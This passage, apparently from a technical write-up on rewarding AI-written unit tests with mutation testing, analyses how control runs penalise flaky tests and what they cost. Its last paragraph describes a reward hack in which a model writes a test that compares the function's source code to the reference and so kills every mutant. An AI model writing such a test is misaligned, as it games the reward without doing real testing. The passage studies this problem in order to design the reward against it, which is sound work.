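A useless test gets zero on average, whatever its failure probability. Any flakiness lowers the expected reward of a test that detects something. The distinct-words test, with *s* = 1/3 and *p* = 1/2, would get 1/12 instead of the 1/3 it gets without controls. A sound test with the same input would still get 1/3.

Subtracting the share of controls that fail also removes the average gain from leftover state. If `test_save_words` passes its reference check and then runs on 50 mutants and ten controls in the same container, it fails on all 60, so both shares are 1 and the reward is zero. The controls must run in the same container as the mutants, mixed among them in random order, because a control in a fresh container would not expose the problem.

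Any single reward would still depend on luck. A useless test with *p* = 0.05 passes all ten controls 60% of the time, and any false kills on the mutants then count in full. Negative scores balance this out on average, but a filter that keeps the best of many tests would select those that scored well by luck.

A stricter rule would give no reward to a test that fails on any control. Each control would then act as another reference check, run under the same conditions as the mutants. With one ordinary reference check and ten controls, a useless test with a constant failure probability could score at most 3.2% on average.

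Suppose instead that a test fails 1% of the time on an idle machine and 30% of the time under load, and the mutants run under load. With eleven reference runs on an idle machine, the test would still falsely kill 27% of the mutants on average. If ten of the eleven runs were controls under load, the figure would fall to 0.8%.

Ten controls for every 50 mutants would add about 12% to training time if running tests takes 60% of it, as assumed earlier. The stricter rule would also reject sound tests more often on unreliable machines, as extra reference checks do.

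Controls can't expose a wrong test that always passes on the reference implementation. The coin test with the fixed seed would pass on every control and still fail on the harmless mutant. Ockhamareto's prompt includes the reference implementation, so a model could also write a test that reads the function's source code and fails if it differs from the reference. Such a test would pass on every control and kill every mutant, including the equivalent ones, without being flaky.
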